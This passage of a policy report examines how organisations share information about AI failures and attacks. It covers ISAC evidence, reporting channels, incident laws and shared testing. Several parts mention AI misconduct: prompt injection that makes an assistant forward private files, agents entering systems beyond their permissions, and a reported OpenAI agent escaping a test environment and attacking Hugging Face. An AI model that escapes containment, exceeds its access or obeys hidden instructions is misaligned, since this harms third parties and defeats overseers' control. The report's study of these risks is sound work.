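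The nearest evidence concerns a different kind of sharing, in which hospitals pass patients' records to one another through networks called health information exchanges. Wattal and colleagues, in *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?*, followed more than 3,000 US hospitals from 2010 to 2015 and found that joining an exchange cut the likelihood of a breach by about 35%.

They dealt with selection in three ways. A difference-in-differences comparison compares the change in breaches at hospitals that joined with the change over the same years at hospitals that did not, which removes the effect of lasting differences between the two groups, such as wealth. Matching restricts the comparison to similar hospitals. Instrumental variables rely on an outside factor that makes a hospital more likely to join but should not affect its breaches in any other way. Each method has weaknesses, but together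 they are far more convincing than a count of members.

The result may not apply to ISACs, because the exchanges were not created to circulate warnings. They set up secure connections and promoted security practices among participants, and hospitals that joined then installed more security software. Those practices may have caused the improvement. This is a reason for an AI consortium to consider setting membership conditions as well as sending alerts. For example, it could require members to keep an inventory of their AI tools and test each one before use.

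### What shared threat data adds

Researchers know more about the data itself. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) summarises comparisons between threat feeds, from free lists to the most expensive commercial services. All the comparisons found very little overlap, with most entries appearing in only one source. In an older study of phishing, which uses fake websites to steal passwords, security companies missed many sites that their competitors had already found, even though the sites were aimed at their own clients.

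Low overlap between feeds is the best argument for pooling. Suppose two feeds each list 10,000 malicious addresses and share 100. If each feed were a random sample of all malicious addresses, the total would be about 10,000 × 10,000 / 100, or one million, and each feed would cover only 1% of it. But real feeds are not random samples. Companies that collect data in different ways will share fewer addresses than chance would predict, so the true total could be much lower. Some entries that appear in only one feed may also be mistakes.

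One test of pooling was a volunteer project called the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition. Joshua Saxe, a specialist at the security company Sophos, founded it in March 2020 to collect information on threats that exploited the pandemic, such as websites selling fake protective equipment. More than 4,000 people and organisations signed up within three months, and the coalition published a free blocklist of malicious internet domains. Bouwman and colleagues tracked the domains on the list and recorded when browsers and domain registration companies acted against them.

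At least one of those existing defences had acted against 58.4% of the 46,832 domains before the coalition listed them. For the other 41.6%, the list protected its users earlier than those defences did, or where they never acted at all. The coalition did better on the pandemic, its original subject. Existing defences had acted first against only 25.1% of the domains with pandemic-related words in their names, so the list added something for about 75% of them, but the whole list included only 1,229 such domains.

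The coalition had drifted from its purpose because of how it checked submissions. At first, volunteers examined each one by hand. The organisers then switched to VirusTotal, a service that runs a suspicious domain past 84 scanners, to handle the volume. A domain was listed automatically if at least ten scanners flagged it and dropped if fewer than four did. Those in between needed manual review. Only about two dozen of the scanners detected a meaningful share of these threats, so almost half of the useful ones generally had to flag a domain already for it to be listed automatically. Before the switch, up to 73% of a much shorter list concerned the pandemic. Afterwards the share was never above 4%, and domains containing "whatsapp" outnumbered those with any pandemic-related word.

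The size of the membership mattered less than the organisers had hoped. Of the 738 people admitted to the group for submitting indicators, 47 submitted any, and ten of them supplied 90% of the indicators. Only about 5% of the domains that members submitted reached the blocklist, and most of the blocklist came from security companies. Activity peaked within two weeks of the founding, and by July the public channels had only a few posts a day.

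Still, this is the best evidence that pooling improves coverage. *Who Shares What?* (2024), a study of security conference presentations, reviews research on threat data and singles out the coalition as an encouraging result in a field where researchers otherwise question the data's quality. Bouwman and colleagues measured coverage and speed, but not how many people the list saved from fraud.

### Whether recipients act on it

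It is harder to find out how often members act on a warning. The clearest case is Quad9, a free service that looks up internet addresses for its users and blocks malicious ones. Before May 2020, Quad9 blocked as few as 30% of the domains on the coalition's list. It then began loading the list automatically and blocked nearly all of them, which protected its users without requiring them to read alerts.

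Sharing serves organisations less well when they have to judge indicators for themselves. Since 2016, the agency CISA has run a free service, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which passes indicators between the computers of government agencies, companies and ISACs. The Department of Homeland Security inspector general's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022) drew on interviews with three federal agencies and five other participants. They generally said that the indicators were not consistently useful. Most came without enough context to show why an address was suspicious or what to do about it, and some addresses turned out to be harmless. A company that blocks a harmless address may cut itself off from a supplier, and after a few such mistakes its staff will probably stop trusting the feed.

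Eight interviews are a small basis for judging a national programme, and later feedback was more favourable. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) reports that the ten private participants who gave feedback found AIS useful and effective. The inspectors had asked 135 participants. Those who found the service useful may have been more willing to reply, so the ten replies are not conclusive either. Neither review counted how many indicators participants used to block something.

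### The decline of Automated Indicator Sharing

Participation is easier to count. The 2025 report gives these figures for AIS, with defensive measures included in the last row:

| | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal participants | 33 | 52 | 18 | 17 | 18 |
| Other participants | 155 | 252 | 117 | 71 | 87 |
| Indicators shared | 1.7 million | 12.0 million | 0.8 million | 1.1 million | 10.3 million |

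The number of participants fell by 65%, from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024, which DHS OIG blamed on inadequate outreach by CISA. Changes in the volume of indicators mostly reflect individual contributors joining or leaving. The volume collapsed in 2022 because a federal partner stopped supplying about nine million indicators, and it recovered in 2024 because one private security platform joined. That platform supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants.

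IT-ISAC objects that a count of direct participants misses most of the recipients. Thousands of companies belong to ISACs that receive the AIS feed and pass it on, and security vendors build the same data into products they sell. The objection is sound on this point, and the inspector general's 2022 report describes the same indirect routes. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 direct participants, but perhaps only a few thousand dollars a year for each organisation reached directly or indirectly.

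But nobody has counted the indirect recipients, and companies with access to a feed may not use it. The objection also doesn't address the dependence on one contributor, since a company that gets the feed through an ISAC loses the same indicators if that contributor leaves. IT-ISAC partly concedes the point about AIS. It argues that the programme solved a problem analysts had in 2015, when they were still copying indicators out of spreadsheets, and that security teams now have plenty of indicators and want the few that are relevant to them. It thinks success should be measured by whether sharing helps members reduce their risk. That is the right test, but IT-ISAC offers only examples as evidence that it passes.

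### What the success stories can establish

The largest collection of examples is the paper "The Successes of Cybersecurity Information Sharing". Turetsky, Nussbaum and Tatar (2020) summarise it and retell four of its cases in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Success Stories*. They gathered the stories from ISACs and their members in finance, health, aviation, defence and other sectors, and kept most of the organisations anonymous.

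The most persuasive case concerned attacks aimed at the November shopping season. A large retailer discovered a new piece of malicious software and traced it to a phishing email. It warned at least three competitors in time for them to search their own systems, find the same software and, by their own account, avoid harm. The retailer also told one of its ISACs, whose analysts found that the attackers had targeted as many as thirty retailers. However, the three competitors heard directly from the retailer rather than through the ISAC, so an informal group of security managers who knew one another might have worked as well.

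Another case is closer to what an AI consortium would do. An ISAC learned from the government that some video-streaming devices were sending signals to a country in Eastern Europe. It warned members that used the devices and worked with the manufacturer to find and correct the fault in the manufacturer's supply chain. The manufacturer could remove the problem at its source, so the ISAC did not have to give each member something to block. In a similar example from IT-ISAC, a member found a flaw in a vendor's product and shared the details, so others could protect themselves two weeks before the vendor released a fix.

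These cases show that sharing sometimes prevents harm, but not how often. Turetsky and colleagues wanted stories that would help ISACs recruit members and persuade executives, so they collected successes rather than warnings that arrived late or went unread. They argue that successes in so many sectors are "neither isolated nor rare". The range of sectors suggests that successes are not confined to one industry, but nobody can tell whether successes are rare without knowing how many warnings went out.

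Some centres report problems. Between June and September 2023, Popow and Zalewska-Czajczyńska surveyed ten ISACs that operate in Europe. Asked for their main challenges, nine named inactive members, five named difficulty in building trust and four named a lack of resources. None chose competition between members, although most had private companies as members. The survey did not cover whether attacks had become less frequent or less costly. Only ten of the fifteen suitable organisations the researchers identified responded, and one very active centre could look quite different from the rest.

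### What is known about small members

Small organisations do join information-sharing centres. FS-ISAC had about 7,000 members in October 2017, including banks and credit unions of all sizes, and none of the ten European centres used size as a criterion for admission. But Weiss did not break down the breach figures by organisation size, and there seem to be no other figures on whether small ISAC members suffer fewer attacks.

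The limited evidence suggests that smaller organisations benefit less from information sharing. DHS OIG found that smaller agencies and companies lacked the staff to share indicators through AIS. They could write a report and email it, but they could not convert it into the required format. Some federal agencies could filter out doubtful indicators, but other recipients might have neither the expertise nor the tools to do so. Even in the study of record exchanges, breaches fell more at hospitals with more sophisticated clinical IT, which a twenty-bed hospital is unlikely to have.

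Small members may also miss the most valuable conversations. Sedenberg and Dempsey found that the larger a group is, the less sensitive the information its members will share, because each new member might leak it. In 2016 eight of the largest US banks formed their own group for sharing threat information, one of about two dozen within or associated with FS-ISAC. A community bank would still receive the general alerts but might not hear what the big banks told one another. Exchanges that companies set up themselves often require every participant to contribute, which can exclude small firms.

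Many small organisations benefit from information sharing indirectly, by buying antivirus software or hiring a company to manage their security. The provider takes part in the exchanges, decides which warnings matter and updates its customers' defences. Sedenberg and Dempsey point out that this reaches organisations that could never handle a raw feed, though the customers have no say in how it works and find it hard to judge whether they are getting value for money. A sector consortium could do the same job under its members' control, but it would have to offer more than most ISACs do. Only one of the ten European centres named technical support and advice among its main objectives, and only one named coordinating incident response. Each could choose only three, so others may provide some help of this kind, but it is evidently not a priority.

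### What carries over to AI failures

Most AI failures that a small deployer encounters will be accidents. When a note-taking tool leaves an allergy out of its notes on a long consultation, there is no attacker whose address could be blocked. The closest thing to an indicator is the product's name and version number, which a computer could check against each member's inventory to find who is at risk. People would then still have to read the alert, change how they check notes, and press the vendor for a fix.

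The consortium therefore can't send nearly as many warnings as an ISAC. If a hospital's safety officer needs twenty minutes to read an alert and tell the right staff, ten alerts a week would take more than three hours. The complaints about missing context apply even more strongly to alerts about AI tools, because such an alert is almost all context.

Warnings about accidents can stay useful for longer than warnings about attacks. Attackers abandon a domain and register another, so threat data goes out of date quickly. When Bouwman and colleagues visited 250 domains within four hours of their being listed, 71% were already unavailable. A fault in a note-taking tool stays until somebody changes the software, so a warning about it can remain useful for months. However, the vendor may change the underlying model without notice, so every alert needs a date and a version. Secrecy also matters less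 for accidents, since there is usually no attacker who could learn from a published warning. The exceptions are attacks on AI systems, such as an email with hidden instructions that trick an AI assistant into forwarding private files. In those cases, the sender's address or the hidden text can serve as an indicator, which existing ISACs could circulate.

The coalition's trouble with vetting is another reason not to make the desk wait for three reports before it warns anyone. That rule would delay warnings most for new and rare faults, which members are least likely to know about already. The desk could avoid this delay by sending early alerts marked as unconfirmed, provided members understand the label. The history of AIS also shows the risk of relying on one contributor. If a single large hospital with its own AI team supplied most of the reports, the desk could lose most of its information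 when that hospital left.

### A study that would settle the question

Health-ISAC could use existing records to get a first answer on whether membership reduces harm from cyberattacks. It presumably knows when each member joined, and two studies have already linked the public breach list to data on individual hospitals for other purposes. *Assessing the impact of health information exchange on hospital data breach risk* covered 4,936 hospitals from 2010 to 2017, and *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals* (Clement, 2023) examined mergers. A study of ISAC membership would compare each hospital's breaches before and after it joined with breaches at hospitals that joined later, because those hospitals also wanted to be members at some point.

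A study of hospitals that join an ISAC would have to allow for other changes around the time they join. Clement found that breaches more than doubled in the two years after a merger, and a hospital may acquire an ISAC membership when a larger system buys it. Some hospitals may also join because they have just had a breach. Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, study how firms change their defences after an attack, and any improvement from those changes could look like a benefit of membership. Breaches are also rare. If 500 hospitals joined and 2% of them would normally have a listed breach each year, a 35% reduction would prevent only three or four breaches a year, so the study would need many years of data.

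An AI consortium could do better by planning the study before it opens. Suppose 240 small hospitals apply and the desk can take on only sixty every six months. A lottery would decide the order. For the first six months nobody would be a member, and then one group of sixty would enter at the start of each of the next four periods. All 240 hospitals chose to apply, and chance alone would determine when each one entered, so differences in money or enthusiasm could not explain the result. Analysts could then fit this equation:

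*Y*(*h*, *t*) = *a*(*h*) + *b*(*t*) + *βD*(*h*, *t*) + error

*Y* is the rate of harmful errors at hospital *h* in period *t*. *a* accounts for lasting differences between hospitals, and *b* accounts for changes that affect all of them, such as a better version of the tool. *D* is 1 once the hospital has joined and 0 before, so *β* is the effect of membership.

The number of incident reports doesn't measure the error rate, so reviewers who did not know which hospitals had joined would check a random sample of signed notes against the recordings and count errors that could have changed treatment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 2% of notes with such an error to 1.5% due to membership, the study would need about 10,800 notes from member hospitals and the same number from hospitals still waiting to join. That is ninety notes per hospital over two and a half years. The real number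 would be higher because notes from the same hospital tend to be similar.

Hospitals waiting to join would still have to receive alerts about faults that could kill someone, because withholding those would be indefensible. The study would therefore measure only the effect of the consortium's other work. It would also miss some of the benefit whenever a vendor fixed the tool for all its customers after an alert from the desk. Error rates would then fall at both members and non-members, and *β* would be close to zero even though the consortium had worked. To detect this, the researchers would need to record when the desk first told the vendor about each fault, when the fix came out, and whether the vendor had already known about the fault.

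## Where can a small deployer report or learn of AI failures today?

Small deployers can already report AI failures to several organisations, but most of these mainly want reports of attacks, or of harm serious enough to reach the news. The exception is health care. Since August 2026, US hospitals have been able to report ordinary errors by AI tools to outside experts and learn what the experts found. Banks, councils and schools seem to have no equivalent.

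*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies seven ways reporting systems differ and draws lessons from nine cases in safety-critical industries. The differences include who may report, whether harm must already have happened, and what the recipient does with a report. The last matters especially to small deployers, because most have no staff who could find the cause of a failure.

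### Reporting in health care

The non-profit ECRI added AI to its Problem Reporting Network, which has taken reports about medical devices and other technology since 1972. Any US health-care provider or clinician can report to it confidentially and for free, and ECRI wants reports of near misses as well as harm. The pharmacist who stopped the amoxicillin could have reported the missing allergy there. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts triage and investigate every submission, then tell the submitter what they found. If a product proves dangerous, ECRI issues a hazard report that describes the problem and advises manufacturers, hospitals and regulators on how to reduce the risk.

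This is much of what a consortium's desk would do, although a desk with an inventory of its members' tools could also contact the hospitals at risk directly. A hospital using ECRI also needs to choose between the Problem Reporting Network and ECRI's separate PSO programme. ECRI promises confidentiality for reports to the Network, but the legal privilege in the 2005 Act covers material that a hospital prepares for a PSO.

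ECRI's announcement gives no count of AI-related reports. It mentions more than eight million reports to the PSO, but those cover safety events of every kind.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about eleven people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Even if the sample had been random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 15%. People who had seen errors may also have been more willing to respond.

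The 35% who were unsure are more informative. Their jobs include knowing about safety events, yet they could not say whether an AI tool had given them a wrong answer during the year. A better reporting channel will not help with failures that nobody recognises.

Before ECRI's channel opened, hospitals were already officially encouraged to report AI errors. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in 2025 by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), recommends voluntary, "blinded" reporting to an independent organisation that can share the lessons without revealing which hospital reported. The Joint Commission accredits most US hospitals, and CHAI brings together health-care organisations and technology companies. The paper's examples of reportable events include unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and a sharp drop in performance after an update, whether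 or not a patient was harmed.

Guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) advises hospitals to report AI failures through systems they already have, such as their own incident forms and a patient safety organization, and also to the FDA if the tool is a regulated device. It does not create a new channel, though it mentions a registry that CHAI was preparing. The two organizations prefer voluntary reporting partly because they think mandatory rules could hold back innovation.

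Using existing systems spares a small hospital from learning another one, but it scatters the evidence because hospitals report to dozens of different PSOs. In the earlier example, sixty hospitals with the same faulty note-taking tool together produced about one report every eleven weeks. If those hospitals were split evenly among five PSOs, each PSO would receive about one report a year and would need more than three years to collect three. To see the pattern sooner, the PSOs would have to compare their AI reports, but their national network took fourteen years to publish any data.

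### Channels built for attacks

Outside health care, the best-established channel belongs to MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE (2024) launched its AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024 after working with more than 15 companies. Anyone can use a public website to report an attack or accident involving an AI system. MITRE shares the anonymised data only with a group of trusted contributors. An organisation that submits a report is considered for that group but may not be admitted, so a small bank could report a failure and never see anyone else's.

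The data format suits attacks better than accidents. MITRE based its reports on STIX 2.1, a standard that lets security software exchange descriptions of threats (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024, *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*). A STIX file, called a bundle, is a set of records that a computer can link, for example to connect a malicious file with the group that uses it. MITRE adapted this to record the AI components involved, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. An ISAC's computers could read such a report automatically. But the missed allergy had no attacker, and a standard for describing cyberattacks was not designed to capture the length of the consultation, which was the fact that solved the case.

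It is unclear how much the incident-sharing site is used. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes the wider project's work up to an April 2026 release but does not mention the site or give a count of reports. ATLAS is MITRE's public catalogue of ways to attack and defend AI systems. The project had added more than 45 attack techniques and 20 case studies, made it easier for outsiders to propose entries, and helped produce a first rapid-response report on an emerging threat. MITRE now updates the catalogue every month.

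ATLAS is free to read, so a small deployer can depend on it more than on the restricted incident data, although it is intended for security specialists. The project team also wrote code that could help the town council test its chatbot, and planned to release it publicly. The code simulates prompt injection, an attack that inserts instructions into the text a chatbot reads. A council with one IT employee would probably have to pay a contractor to run it.

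The project's partners are also mostly large. JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and the hospital chain HCA Healthcare are on both the 2024 and 2026 lists. FS-ISAC, whose members include small banks and credit unions, was a partner in 2024 but is not on the 2026 list.

The US government has its own voluntary process for security incidents. In January 2025 the agency CISA released an AI playbook for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with companies and foreign governments. The playbook explains how partners can share information about cybersecurity incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, which protections apply, and what the agency does with a report. Other organisations can apply to join the partnership. A community bank could use the process to report an attack on its payment model, but not to report that the model had wrongly flagged families when no attack was involved.

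GOLD EAGLE, a newer federal clearinghouse, uses advanced AI to collect software vulnerabilities and decide which to fix first (White House, 2026). It would handle a flaw that let strangers read residents' conversations with the council's chatbot, but not a wrong benefits deadline. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of War run the programme, which was already taking in vulnerabilities when the White House announced it on July 14, 2026.

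Participation in GOLD EAGLE is voluntary, but two weeks after the launch the government had not explained how companies could take part or how it would protect their submissions, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The executive order behind the programme names rural hospitals and community banks as organisations that should get easier access to security tools. In the meantime, a small deployer that finds a security flaw can report it through VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University has run since 2020 and to which GOLD EAGLE sends selected reports. VINCE puts the finder in touch with the vendor and accepts some reports anonymously.

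### A proposed exchange for AI incidents

The proposal most like a consortium's reporting desk was the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). On August 4, 2026, participants in the Open Secure AI Alliance, an NVIDIA-led group of more than 120 technology organisations, asked for comments on it. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents the proposal as the start of a public discussion, so SAFE was not yet taking reports.

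Small deployers could in principle join SAFE. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the draft invites model deployers, critical infrastructure operators, AI developers and independent researchers. Government agencies could observe but would have no control. Under the principles described in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), members would report security incidents and near misses in confidence, analysts would study them without assigning blame, and no single vendor could control the findings. SAFE might also publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings for others to reuse.

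Reusable tests would help a small organisation more than another stream of alerts, because somebody else would already have done the expert work. But the draft's list of reportable events is narrow. Members would report an AI system that enters or exploits someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. This would cover a scheduling assistant that emailed patients' records to a stranger, but not a note-taking tool that omitted a patient's allergy.

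The deadlines could also deter small members. Channel Dive reports that members would have 72 hours to notify customers of a credible data exposure, four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, subject to security and legal limits. The council's one IT employee would have to do all this while repairing the damage. A consortium could join SAFE on its members' behalf and write the reports for them.

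One good reason to build something new, which Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs gave Muncaster, is that the usual system for disclosing software flaws assumes a vendor can issue a patch and give the flaw an identifying number. When an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) finds and uses access it should not have had, there may be nothing to patch, and the agent may behave differently the next time. Krell expects the most valuable reports to be of near misses, in which an agent tests a boundary and fails to cross it, because those never become public. The same reasoning applies to many everyday errors that SAFE would leave out.

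### What the public databases collect

Anyone can search the AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs. Members of the public submit incidents, usually with a link to a news article, and editors check each submission and group articles about the same event. The database holds more than a thousand incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is larger, with thousands of entries, because software compiles it from news around the world. The software picks out articles about harm from AI, or about events that could plausibly lead to harm, and sorts them into entries.

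Both collections rely mainly on the press, so they mostly contain failures that journalists heard about and thought worth reporting. In 2024 journalists found that New York City's chatbot for businesses was wrongly telling employers they could take a share of workers' tips. The story received wide coverage and entered the AI Incident Database. A town of 8,000 people could run a chatbot with the same fault for years before any reporter tested it. The near miss with amoxicillin would almost certainly never appear, because the patient was unhurt and nobody sued.

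The number of entries about a product is an even worse guide to its failure rate than the number of reports to a confidential desk, because entries increase with the vendor's fame and with public interest in AI. News articles also rarely give the software version or settings, which a deployer needs to tell whether it is at risk.

The databases are free, require no membership, and are still useful before a purchase. An official considering a chatbot can spend an hour reading how other governments' chatbots have failed, then test the one on offer with the questions those chatbots got wrong. But a council that submits its own mistake to a public database gives up confidentiality and should not expect an investigation.

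### Two bodies called AI-ISAC

The federal government has promised a centre for AI threats, but there is no public sign that it has opened. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to circulate information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The plan assigned the task jointly to Homeland Security, the White House's cyber office and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry.

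The last detailed public update on the planned AI info-sharing center seems to date from February 3, 2026. Nick Andersen, then a senior official at the agency CISA, said a draft memo was going through the government and officials were considering several options, but he could not give a launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* adds that officials were trying not to duplicate what companies had already built.

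In August, Andersen, by then the agency's acting director, spoke about information sharing at the Black Hat security conference. CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) reports that Andersen cited GOLD EAGLE as an example of working with industry, and its account of the event does not mention the AI-ISAC. The administration may have shifted its attention to GOLD EAGLE, though no official appears to have announced that the older AI-ISAC plan has been dropped.

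Anyone who searches for the AI-ISAC may find a private organization instead of the federal centre in the Action Plan. AI-ISAC's press release *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced the private organization's launch on October 22, 2025. The organization belongs to the International Association of Certified ISAOs, which is made up of information-sharing groups, and has its headquarters in an education building at NASA's Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Andersen was still describing the federal centre as unbuilt more than three months after that launch, but the private organization's address and the former federal officials who spoke at its launch could easily lead people to confuse the two.

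The private AI-ISAC offers intelligence on threats and defences, along with education, and invites interested organisations to email for membership details. Its launch announcement does not include the price, the number of members or what members must report. A small deployer should ask about all three before joining, and about whether the centre investigates accidents.

### Does AI need a centre of its own?

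IT-ISAC, the technology companies' centre, opposed the federal plan soon after it appeared. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is only one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created a separate ISAC for phishing or malware. Members need to see all the threats they face, in order of priority. Existing centres already discuss AI threats, exchange information through a national council, and know how an attack would affect their industries. The government can already send them any intelligence it has about AI threats.

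IT-ISAC has a stake in the answer, because a new centre could compete with it for members and attention, but the argument is still strong for small organisations. A community bank that belongs to FS-ISAC would gain little from a second subscription that sent it many of the same warnings, and its only security employee would have twice as much to read.

Arguments for a new body usually concern dangers that existing ISACs do not handle. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an "AI threat fusion center" to connect the government with frontier developers. Hersman argues that organisations already have ways to share information about cyberattacks, but that government and industry have none for the misuse of AI in biology, where the most useful intelligence is highly classified. In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for more than two weeks, and Hersman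 compares the improvised dealings between the two sides to a "pickup game". A fusion centre might prevent a repeat, but it would offer little useful information to a twenty-bed hospital.

The two sides are mostly discussing different problems. IT-ISAC is persuasive about attacks on ordinary organisations, and Hersman about secret intelligence that only a few developers can use. Neither addresses accidents. Existing ISACs sometimes deal with faulty products, as one did with the streaming devices that sent signals abroad, but they employ security analysts, who may know nothing about sepsis or benefits rules. A sector consortium could fill this gap without competing with an ISAC if it passed reports of attacks to the ISAC and handled accidents itself.

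One good argument for a body that covers every sector is that the same general-purpose model may be used in a hospital's note-taking tool, a bank's customer-service system and a council's chatbot. If an update made the model worse at summarising long documents, each sector might see only one or two odd failures. Separate consortia could catch this if they recorded the underlying model as well as the product in each report and regularly compared records, though they would often have to ask the vendor which model it uses.

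For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts identified and ranked the needs of AI security. They placed information and incident sharing second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Some of the researchers who wrote the report work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, but they do not list incident sharing among the recommendations aligned with their businesses.

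The ranking reflects a small group's judgement, not evidence that sharing works, and the report is mainly about protecting frontier AI. Small deployers might benefit more from the proposal ranked first for cost-effectiveness, a free collection of trusted security tools, guidance and training materials.

### What the White House task force discussed

President Trump's AI task force met on November 12, 2026, and discussed how to encourage critical industries to report AI-powered cyberattacks. Members considered ways for operators to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to an administration spokesperson cited in Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). Emil Michael, the task force's vice chair and the Defense Department's technology lead, also described progress on national standards for AI developers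 to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information.

EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that the task force had not adopted a rule or a new legal protection. It has a subcommittee on incident reporting and response, and another that coordinates with private infrastructure operators. A hospital or bank could benefit if their work led to legal protection for reports, though the discussion concerned attacks and security flaws rather than ordinary errors. Schools and small firms outside the critical sectors might not benefit at all.

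CISA, the agency with the most experience of such reporting, appears to have had little part in the plans for the White House's AI task force. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found that CISA was missing from the public discussion of the task force, and experts warned that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it.

Developers' own record helps explain the interest in common standards. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and other developers later disclosed further escapes, but Reuters reports that the disclosures often came weeks or months after the event, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found out. If companies with large safety teams and lawyers are slow to disclose failures, a consortium should not expect small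 hospitals to report theirs without protection and some practical benefit.

### Whom the reporting laws cover

State laws on AI incidents apply to the companies that build frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report within 72 hours. A similar law in Illinois takes effect at the start of 2027.

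None of these laws requires a hospital to report a failure of an AI tool it has bought. California does let members of the public, including small deployers, report critical safety incidents, and from 2027 the state must publish a yearly summary with identifying details removed. But the definition covers events such as a loss of control over a frontier model that injures someone, or harm on a catastrophic scale, so almost nothing that goes wrong in a small organisation would count. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the large developers' industry body, accepts that many near misses will fall below the threshold of any formal reporting system even though they may matter for safety.

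The EU AI Act requires deployers to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. A deployer that identifies one must immediately inform the system's provider, usually its developer, and then the importer or distributor and the national authority. The provider must also report the incident to the authority, normally within 15 days. The deployer does not need to establish the cause, so an organisation that is unable to do so can still report.

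These duties are not yet in effect. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. By contrast, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later.

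Even after 2028, the Act would miss many of the failures small deployers encounter. If the three invented organisations were in the EU, the bank's payment model would probably fall outside the high-risk category, because the Act exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from its rule on credit scoring. The council's chatbot would probably fall outside it too, as long as it only answered questions and did not decide who received benefits. The hospital's sepsis model would probably count as a medical device, but Europe's separate device rules already cover reports of patient injuries.

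Older sector-specific laws apply more directly to small US deployers. Hospitals must report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days if a medical device may have caused or contributed to it, and must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. These rules cover AI that the FDA regulates as a device and apply to hospitals of any size. Banks have 36 hours to tell their federal regulator about a computer incident that seriously disrupts their services, but this rule would not require them to report a model that wrongly blocked a few rent payments.

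### Which failures have a channel

A deployer can and should report AI failures to its vendor, but the vendor doesn't have to warn its other customers unless a law or contract requires it. The table lists the outside channels for a small US deployer in December 2026.

| Type of failure | Example | Outside channel | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error by a clinical AI tool | Draft note omits an allergy | ECRI or another PSO | Reports are scattered among PSOs, with no public count |
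| Death or serious injury involving a regulated device | Sepsis software gives no alert and a patient dies | FDA and manufacturer, as the law requires | Excludes near misses and many documentation tools |
| Attack on an AI system | Hidden instructions make an assistant forward private files | MITRE, CISA or the sector's ISAC | Small deployers may lack staff to write reports or use the results |
| Security flaw in AI software | Chatbot lets strangers read residents' conversations | VINCE | GOLD EAGLE's terms for participants were unclear at its launch |
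| AI agent exceeds its permissions | Purchasing agent enters a supplier's private system | MITRE; SAFE if it opens | No dedicated exchange in operation |
| Wrong decision by a bank's model | Rent payment blocked as suspicious | No dedicated channel | No confidential desk that investigates accidents |
| Wrong answer from a public body's chatbot | Resident misses a benefits deadline | AI Incident Database | No confidentiality, and near misses rarely appear |
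| Error in a school or small firm | Marking tool penalises pupils who are still learning English | AI Incident Database | No investigation and no warning to other users |

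## Can organisations share the work of testing an AI system?

Testing can find faults before a tool is in use, which incident reports can't, and organisations can share much of the work. A consortium can design a test, write the test cases and check a vendor's claims once for all its members. But it can't establish from a distance how well the tool works in a particular hospital or council, because that depends on the people the organisation serves, the data the tool receives and what staff do with the output.

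### A sepsis model that fell short of its developer's figures

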